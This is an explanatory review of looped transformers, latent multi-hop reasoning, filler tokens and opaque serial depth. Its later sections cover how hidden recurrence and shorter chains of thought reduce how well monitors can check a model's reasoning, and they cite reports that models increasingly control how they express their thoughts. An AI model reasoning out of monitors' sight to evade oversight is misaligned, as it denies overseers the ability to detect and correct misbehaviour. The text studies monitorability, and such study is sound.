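| 4 layers, 6 loops | −4.5 |

Each looped model beat an unlooped model with the same number of distinct layers. But at equal depth, looping showed no consistent advantage, and heavy parameter sharing hurt performance.

Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted separate exchange rates to the loss on correct answers in different kinds of test. The rate was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. Loops therefore helped more on these tests than the average loss suggests, but still less than distinct layers. For mathematical word problems and simple reasoning puzzles, the differences between designs were no larger than those between repeated training runs. In the larger pair of models, the looped model had 41% as many parameters as the other and did about as well on the puzzles. The gap between them was widest on factual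 questions.

The best result for loops at equal compute comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared two mixture-of-experts models. One has 112 distinct layers and 32 billion parameters. The other uses the looped Huginn design to reach the same depth with 28 stored layers and 8 billion parameters. Both trained on 500 billion tokens with about the same computation per token.

| Test | 112 distinct layers | Looped model |
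|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 56.1% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| MATH-500 | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| DROP | 56.8% | 59.7% |

The looped model matched or beat the larger one on three tests that involve reasoning, but did much worse on factual recall and programming. Without experts, the 112-layer model had scored 47.6% on MATH-500, compared with 27.4% for the looped model. Experts may help because the router can choose different ones in each loop, so the loops do not all have to use the same weights. When Huang and colleagues forced later loops to reuse the experts chosen in the first, accuracy fell on all six tests they tried. They trained each design only once, so a difference of three points could be partly due to chance.

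The ten tasks used to evaluate U-MoLT mostly test common sense and factual knowledge, so its higher average is not evidence that loops improve multi-step reasoning.

### When memory is scarce

Loops are attractive when a device has too little memory for more weights. MobileLLM is a 30-layer, 125-million-parameter model for phones. Applying each layer twice in a row raised its average score on common-sense questions from 46.3% to 47.0%. On an iPhone 13, this increased the running time only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 distinct layers took 29.0 milliseconds. The increase was probably small because loading weights takes most of the time on a phone, and the second application can reuse weights the processor has just loaded.

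The advantage is less clear on a server that handles many users at once, because each user's text needs its own cache. In the 20-layer example, an 80 GB processor can hold 105 texts of about 4,000 tokens with the ordinary model, but only 16 if the model repeats all its middle layers eight times. With a smaller repeated block that keeps the depth at 20, it can hold 108, only three more than with the ordinary model, because the weights take up little of the memory.

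### When data is scarce

Loops also help when a developer has more computation than training text to use it on. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Larger models began to memorize the text, and their loss on new text rose. Adding loops delayed this, apparently because overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not on how many layers it runs.

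The best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Looped models matched the best loss of the larger unlooped models with 2.2 times less computation, even after the researchers tuned weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, for each unlooped model. Giving every pass its own weights worked slightly better at the two smallest budgets but worse at the three largest. Sharing weights therefore helped at the larger budgets, unlike in training on fresh text.

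The benefit of loops depends on how many times the training text is repeated. When models trained four times on the same 250 million tokens, the best number of passes through the looped layers stayed between one and two, as it did on fresh text. Developers who repeat their data only a few times may therefore gain little from loops.

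## How much ordinary language models can do in a single pass

Researchers can measure what an ordinary language model can do without loops or written reasoning by making it answer immediately. The model then has to work out at least the first token of its answer in one forward pass. If scale alone extends multi-step reasoning, larger and newer models should manage more steps this way. Most developers of commercial models do not publish the number of layers, so these tests compare generations of models rather than depths.

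### Chained facts

A two-hop question requires using one fact to look up another. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a set of questions with two to four hops for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). Answering one of the three-hop questions requires finding the age at which Alexander Pushkin died (37), the 37th US state to join the union (Nebraska), and that state's flower (goldenrod).

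Greenblatt designed the questions to prevent lucky successes. Always guessing the most common answer for a question type works less than 5% of the time, and the facts are so unrelated that training text is unlikely to combine them. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
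| GPT-4 | 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which helped both models. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The best result, from Gemini 3 Pro, is also the least certain, because users cannot switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt therefore supplied the start of its reply, showed it twenty solved examples and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text.

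Gemini's accuracy falls faster with each added hop than it would if errors were independent. If each hop succeeded independently with the same probability, 60% accuracy on two hops would mean about 77% per hop, which predicts 46% on three hops and 36% on four. The comparison is rough, because questions with more hops also use different facts.

Another of Greenblatt's comparisons adds a single dependent step. The first task is to add two facts that a model can retrieve in parallel, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. The second task is to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, and accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

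In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed two questions to test whether models would still struggle to combine facts by 2026. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168), and both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in about 80% of attempts with extra numbers in the prompt and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

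Difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. He also gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, as a table of every possible entry for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model made no errors on two or three hops and scored above 75% on four. It therefore has enough layers for four chained look-ups when the facts are in the prompt. It may join neighbouring tables in parallel, as in the doubling method, rather than perform the look-ups one at a time.

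Smaller models struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, using prompts of seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a birth year. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. When the model had to work it out from a second person's birth year, most scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50%.

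The same tests included models that update a state linearly as they process the text. Their states could easily hold the seven sentences, but these models did no better. Hybrids of attention and recurrence were also unreliable on two hops. A lack of layers or memory therefore does not explain the failure, since two look-ups need few layers and little memory. The ability seems to emerge late in training, and the success of Opus 4.5 on longer chains suggests that further scaling improves it.

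### Mathematics without writing

Greenblatt ran similar tests on mathematics, where memorized answers are a serious problem. On several well-known collections of competition problems, Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% correctly without writing out any reasoning, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model working out the answers would do worse on the hard ones, so Greenblatt assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar contests. On these, the model's accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

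Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the new problems when it had to answer immediately, compared with 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt raised its score for immediate answers to 51%. With five copies, the model solved about half the problems that would take three to four minutes for a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times, so they are rough.

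The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. People do most arithmetic one operation at a time, whereas a network can do much of it in parallel, so a problem that takes a student four minutes may require fewer serial steps from a network than from the student.

### What blank tokens add

The numbers from 1 to 300 in Greenblatt's prompts are filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem. The model can use their hidden states to carry information from the question to the answer. Like the padding tokens in the proofs, they add room for parallel computation but no depth, so they hardly increase the opaque serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues measure.

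Repeating the question has a similar effect, also without adding layers. In a decoder, the first words of a question cannot attend to later ones, but every word in a second copy can attend to the entire first copy.

Older models did not benefit from filler. In 2023, researchers replaced a commercial model's written chain of thought with dots, and the dots did not improve its answers. In Greenblatt's measurements, Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to improve measurably when the question was repeated or filler was added. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more, from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

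Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined how it works. They used four tasks:

- adding a number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93;
- adding two facts;
- giving one letter of a name that the model must first work out, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana;
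- following a short chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, to find 3da − 79.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without filler | With filler | Kimi K2, without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus number | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 35% |
| Letter of a name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

The largest gains are on the equations, the most serial of the four tasks. In the example, the values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, each computed from the one before. Filler adds no depth, so the models must already have had enough layers for the problems it enabled them to solve, but not enough room to do the work in those layers. Large models don't all benefit equally. Qwen 3 480B, for example, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

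Filler did not help when Brauer and colleagues placed it before the question, where its tokens cannot attend to the question. This counts against the objection that filler merely changes how the model treats the prompt, for example by making a careful answer seem more likely. When placed after the question, dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet in order all worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences worked less well.

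To see what the filler tokens held, Brauer and colleagues applied the model's final decoding step to hidden states from earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact appeared in the first few filler tokens and the second in later ones. In correct answers, the sum then appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing.

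When the model wrote out its reasoning on the equations, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more tokens. This fits the view that filler widens a single pass rather than replacing it with a sequence of passes.

The hidden values affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied the values stored at the filler tokens from the model's pass over the first question into its pass over the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the model gave the first question's answer in only 6.4% of cases, although it changed its answer in 34.7%.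 The model therefore reaches the answer partly through the filler tokens and partly in other ways.

### Where the intermediate fact appears

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked inside pretrained models for both steps of answering a two-hop question. They used 82,020 questions of the form "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". They removed questions that a model could answer through a shortcut, for instance if it said "Yoko Ono" when asked only for the spouse of *Imagine*. They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite being able to answer each half separately.

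To find out what a hidden state represented, the researchers inserted it into another prompt that led the model to describe it. The state at the song's title usually came to represent John Lennon in the earlier layers, and the state at the last word of the question came to represent Yoko Ono in later layers. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared and the share of wrong answers that a repair described below could correct.

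| Model | Layers | First fact: right answers | First fact: wrong answers | Final answer: right answers | Final answer: wrong answers | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 56% |
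| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 62% |

In the columns for wrong answers, "final answer" means the correct name, which could often be decoded even though the model then output something else.

Biran and colleagues suggest that many failures occur because the model finds the first fact too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second. In Llama 3 8B, the first fact appears three layers later in failures than in successes. But the delay is tiny in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the first fact appears slightly earlier in failures.

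Biran and colleagues tested this more directly by taking a hidden state from a later layer, putting it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and letting the pass continue. The state thus went through some of the layers twice, much as in a single loop. The repair produced the right answer in 36% to 62% of the failures when applied at the last word of the question, and in 32% to 66% when applied at the end of the first hop.

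These percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one to use. Even so, the repair adds no parameters or facts, so the model must already have had the information it needed to answer the repaired questions.

The layer numbers also show that the models did not fail simply because they had too few layers. Llama 3 70B typically had the final answer by layer 31 of 80 when it succeeded. If a failure leaves the first fact until layer 29, 51 layers remain. The explanation works only if most of those layers cannot retrieve the second fact, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where upper layers needed their own copies of it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a related account, in which a late layer represents the intermediate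 entity in a form that does not match what retrieval requires, and also proposes looping as the remedy.

In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a two-hop question, using attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another. When completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features related to Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-hop route.

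Real models may not always perform the hops in layer order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that they do, and measurements by Biran and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. At the last word of the question, three of the six models represented the final answer in an earlier layer, on average, than the intermediate name. But the models had already represented the intermediate name at an earlier word, so the hops may still happen in order across the question as a whole.

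### Whether deeper models take more steps

If extra layers let a model take more steps, it should use later layers for harder problems. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no evidence of this in Llama 3.1 70B and several other models.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time while a language model processed school-level word problems, then measured how much this changed what the later layers computed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a large effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the prediction of the next token, but had almost no effect on predictions further along in the text. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and does not compute results for other layers to build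 on.

A score that rises when a model relies more on its later layers did not increase with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a mathematical problem. On individual arithmetic problems, the model also did not perform the later steps of a calculation in later layers.

Their last comparison was between two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained linear functions to predict the deeper model's hidden states from those of the shallower one. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way up in both. The deeper model therefore seems to do similar work in smaller steps, spread over more layers.

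This is evidence that training does not automatically turn added layers into added reasoning steps. But in a comparison of 132 models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally scored higher, even after allowing for other factors related to scale. The extra layers could improve scores by making finer adjustments, without lengthening any chain of reasoning.

The evidence against longer chains has limits. The layer-skipping experiments used ten word problems, and the score used twenty examples per level of difficulty. A measure of each layer's average importance could also miss a few layers that perform a crucial step. Brauer and colleagues did find the earlier values of an equation chain in DeepSeek V3's lower layers and the answer in its higher ones.

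A fixed-depth transformer does not have to use its layers this way. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models were not trained to predict the wording of the question, which is mostly unpredictable. It was strongest in a model that repeats shared layers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the problems mostly did not produce this change, so how a model uses its layers may be hard to alter after general training.

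### Explaining the improvement

The rise from 9.7% to 60% on two-hop questions has several possible causes. Newer models may have more layers or make better use of a similar number. They may also have memorized more combinations of facts or learned more shortcuts. Model size, data and training methods all changed between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so we can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributed.

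Memorization cannot explain every case in which a model combines two facts in a single pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that could not have been in their earlier training. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, a combination they could not have memorized, but they failed to combine two invented facts. How a model learned a fact therefore seems to matter as much as whether it can recall it.

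Exposure during training may account for the difference. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models reached up to 76% accuracy on new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in combined facts during pretraining, but stayed at 1% to 2% for everyone else. A larger model trained on more text will have seen more real people and places in combined facts, so it could improve at composition without learning a general method or gaining any layers.

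Swapping the intermediate fact is a good test for both memorization and shortcuts. If a model's answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when California replaces Texas in its hidden states, the answer depends at least partly on the intermediate fact. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it another way. Researchers could apply this test to successive generations of open models to see whether the share of answers that depend on the intermediate fact rises along with accuracy.

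The most direct evidence supports better use of existing layers. Filler improves accuracy without adding depth, and the repair by Biran and colleagues shows that information already in the weights can be enough when it reaches the right layers. Neither result explains why newer models use filler better than older ones. More layers may also have contributed, and the sharp drop in accuracy after three hops is what a shortage of usable depth would produce.

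Training models with different numbers of layers, but the same number of parameters and the same training text, would show what depth contributes. Varying the amount of training while keeping the layers the same would show how much comes from using them better. The four-hop questions offer another test, since filler did not lift any model much above chance on them. If sending hidden states back through earlier layers let models solve these questions, that would show they had lacked serial steps. If that failed too, the models more likely cannot reliably retrieve or combine the facts.

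## Deployed reasoning models: written steps and reported loops

Commercial models rarely have to answer in a single pass. With the same layers and weights, Claude Opus 4.5 solved twice as many of Greenblatt's contest problems when it could write out its reasoning as when it had to answer immediately. Results like this support the main reply to calls for a new architecture, that a transformer is already recurrent when it reads back the tokens it writes.

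### Recurrence through text

Because each written token becomes input to the bottom layer, a 64-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can apply up to 640,000 layers in sequence, compared with 192 in one pass of the larger Ouro model. The model can also write more when a problem is harder and stop when it has an answer, the same flexibility that Graves's halting unit was meant to allow.

Early chains of thought were short because models imitated worked solutions written by people. Reinforcement learning made the chains longer. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Attempts that check a result or try a second method succeed more often on hard problems, so training makes such attempts more common, and responses grow longer without anyone setting their length. In DeepSeek's 2025 report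 on its R1 models, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's confidence in this approach to a mid-2023 project called RLSlow. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on that model's safety tests, OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

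OpenAI released the reasoning model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and that it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Raschka (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may also contain loops, so these scores do not prove that ordinary layers and written steps are enough.

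### The price of writing

A written token carries at most about 16 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 4,000 times as much. Any result that the lower layers need again has to pass through written tokens. Feeding back the whole hidden state lets more information through, but the gains so far are modest. It raised the scores of Wang, Cai and colleagues' model by one to four points.

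Writing out steps is also slow, because the model must generate each token before it can start the next. At 100 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take 100 seconds, and extra processors do little to reduce that time. Loops save time only if they shorten the text enough. For example, if a second loop doubles the time per token, the model has to use fewer than half as many tokens to answer sooner.

Some steps are hard to put into words, such as judging whether two irregular shapes fit together. A hidden state can also hold several possibilities at once, while a sentence usually describes one. These limits of written reasoning matter most when many such steps follow one another, because a single step can take place within a forward pass, and the model needs to write down only the result.

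These objections concern compute requirements and training. They do not contradict the proofs that a transformer can solve every problem in P if it writes enough steps.

### Reports about GPT-6 Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, which repeats layers within a forward pass. Gizmodo points out that the article cited an anonymous source as saying OpenAI had used the technique only to a "limited" degree. An online post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, adds that the article compared the design to Huginn.

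Pachocki replied on X that he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, "kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This neither confirms nor denies that Astra repeats layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, writes that Pachocki and colleagues described the use of loops as limited. That would confirm that Astra uses them, but the words Kahn quotes from Pachocki do not mention loops.

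| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra repeats some of its layers, to a limited degree | The Information's article | Reported, with no technical confirmation from OpenAI |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's post on X | OpenAI's statement, without figures |
| It runs three or four loops | *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* | An outsider's guess |
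| Its written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's | The system card | OpenAI's own finding, with measurements |

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so Pachocki's ratio does not give Astra's depth in layers. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra's depth could be anywhere from 50 to 200. The guess of three or four loops assumes that Astra stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. For example, with 50 stored layers, four loops would reach the upper limit of 200.

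Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, raised the further possibility that OpenAI has set the number of loops low for now and could easily increase it. Results from Ouro suggest that adding loops would not automatically help, since its scores fell when it ran more loops than in training. Huginn, which trained with a varying number of loops, tolerated changes much better. Whether OpenAI could easily increase Astra’s loops therefore depends on how it trained the model.

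Pachocki promised more details about the architecture, but OpenAI appears not to have published the number of layers or loops by early December. In November, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, still wrote that "some reporting suggests" the loops exist.

Outsiders can instead inspect looped models with public weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka calls the first notable open-weight model of this kind, runs its 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44. Its developers trained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens. They found two passes to be the best trade-off, because more passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower.

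Nanbeige's second pass adds no weights but almost doubles the computation. This is hard to reconcile with Kahn's statement that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. In the comparisons at equal depth, loops mainly saved parameters. They would save that much computation only if the model could be much smaller or generate far less text.

Larger looped models have so far used fewer loops. Huginn trained with an average of 32 loops and Ouro with four. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, trained with two. If Astra follows this pattern, its loops would add modestly to its depth, and it would still do most of its serial computation through text.

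### Opaque serial depth

Claims such as Pachocki's can be compared only if everyone counts depth the same way, and opaque serial depth is a proposed standard. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process of generating an answer as one large circuit, in which the output of each forward pass feeds into the next, and mark the points whose contents people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Published figures are upper limits because nobody knows how to find that circuit in general.

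A 10,000-token answer from the largest Gemma 3 model can involve up to about 117 million dependent operations, with at most 11,662 between one readable token and the next.

The architectures in the table scale very differently. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the width of the hidden states and K the number of hidden reasoning steps. The table omits constant factors.

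| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network that carries a state within each layer | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in K hidden vectors | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The logarithms again come from adding numbers in pairs. In the second design, each step of a hidden path goes up a layer or on to the next token, so the path has at most L + T steps. Hidden-vector reasoning also sends information from the top layer back to the bottom, so the path can climb through all the layers again at every reasoning step.

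Memory-saving methods can create such paths in a looped model too. Suppose Huginn runs 32 loops per token but stores keys and values for only four at a time, overwriting the oldest. The first loop at the next token then reads what the twenty-ninth loop stored at the previous one. A hidden path can gain 28 loops with every token, although no single token passes through more than 32. Limiting the loops per token is therefore not enough to limit opaque serial depth. Pachocki did not specify in his short statement how he counted.

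Sheffield and colleagues give a formula for ordinary transformers that includes the constants. Rounding each logarithm up to a whole number, the depth is about

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

The table applies it to a 64-layer model of width 4,096 with a text of 131,072 tokens, then changes one feature at a time.

| Change | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,248 |
| Twice the text | 5,312 |
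| Twice the width | 5,504 |
| Twice the layers | 10,496 |
| All layers looped four times | 20,992 |
| 1,000 hidden reasoning steps | About 5.2 million |

Opaque serial depth has grown slowly while models have become much larger, because making a model wider adds many parameters but almost no depth. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A loop that doubles the depth would match years of growth at the usual rate.

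### What counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points count as readable. For example, Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on a token for every position and a vector that blends the likely tokens for that position. The model can therefore use several candidate words at once without any sign of this in the text.

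If these intermediate states are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they are readable, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested whether the states are readable. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests when they limited each blend to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. With the probability limit, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

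These findings support the lower figure for this model. But the model makes its blends from the vectors of real words, which keeps them close to language. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could produce states that are much harder to read.

Redwood's version replaces this case-by-case judgement with fixed rules. A point counts as a readable bottleneck if the model first learned from ordinary training data to produce output there that humans can understand, such as text or code. Developers must also not have added new symbols without a human meaning, or trained the model to use words as a code for its hidden states. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can then calculate the depth before training begins.

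The rules are simple, but they don't account for later changes to the text, so Redwood's measure stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish. A low value means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

The numbers also depend on how they are calculated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque serial depth than conventional ones, based on a 28-layer example with a depth of 4,096. Engels and colleagues, however, reported a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger conventional version. Both papers used the same automatic tool, which overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28% compared with hand calculations. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a secret model's depth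 as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both. Pachocki's comparison has this form, but GPT-4's design is not public.

### Why readable steps matter for oversight

If a model reasons in human language, people or other models can check its reasoning for an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, although such monitoring misses some misbehaviour. Their argument rests partly on the architecture of an ordinary transformer, where a result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as a written token. The model therefore has to write out some of its reasoning when a task needs more dependent steps than one pass can perform.

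Hidden recurrence weakens this guarantee by letting a model reason for longer without writing its steps down. Korbak (2025) lists it as one of four threats in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The other three are drift away from readable English, direct training pressure on what the model writes, and indirect training pressure on it.

An ordinary transformer doesn't offer firm protection either. Experts on circuit complexity told the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving that a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much. The explicit designs described earlier are consistent with this, since a hundred layers are enough to combine millions of shuffles. Trained models are far less capable in a single pass than the best possible weights would allow, so the practical protection comes largely from what they have failed to learn. Further training could weaken that protection without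 any change in architecture.

Many of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies adopt loops and add more of them, models could eventually do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Astra's shorter chains of thought

OpenAI uses a set of tests, introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), to measure how useful a model's reasoning is for monitoring. The model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

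On average across these tests, monitors that saw only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also did worse, while those that saw only the model's actions did better. OpenAI calls the overall change a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability and attributes most of it to shorter and less informative reasoning. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap disappeared.

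Astra's system card also refers to tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task the model can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. We would expect this increase if loops had moved reasoning from the text into the hidden states, but also if the model had improved without any added depth.

Raschka argues that repeating layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, just as extra layers do. A model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but so may any larger model. In a longer article, which the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) published in translation, he adds that stronger models need fewer written steps because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to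 reach similar performance, but people do not generally take this as evidence that Sol hides its reasoning.

This comparison shows that shorter reasoning does not require loops, but loops may still have contributed to Astra's. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's shorter reasoning. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as shallow as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so even if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, it could be two or three times that of its predecessor.

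A rough calculation makes this plausible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* draws on its author's work on a study of open-weight models, in which the length of task a model could do without writing out its steps doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 2.4 times as many layers. The author has limited confidence in the figure because deeper models also differed in other ways. Repeated layers also usually help less than distinct ones, so a looped model would need more depth for the same improvement.

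Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that the monitorability of written reasoning is declining for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture. Tech Brew quotes him as saying that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become better at controlling how they express their thoughts. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain this increase in control, but it does not say the same about the overall decline in monitorability. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of loops, so these statements do not settle whether loops contribute to the decline.

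Observing the released models cannot fill this gap. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the training data and the reinforcement learning, and perhaps the size and depth. Any of these changes could have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score, shortened the reasoning or improved answers given without written reasoning. Even a complete description of the architecture would establish only that the loops exist, not what they contribute. To begin measuring that contribution in Huginn, Geiping and colleagues had to train a matching model without repeated layers, and only OpenAI could do the same for Astra.
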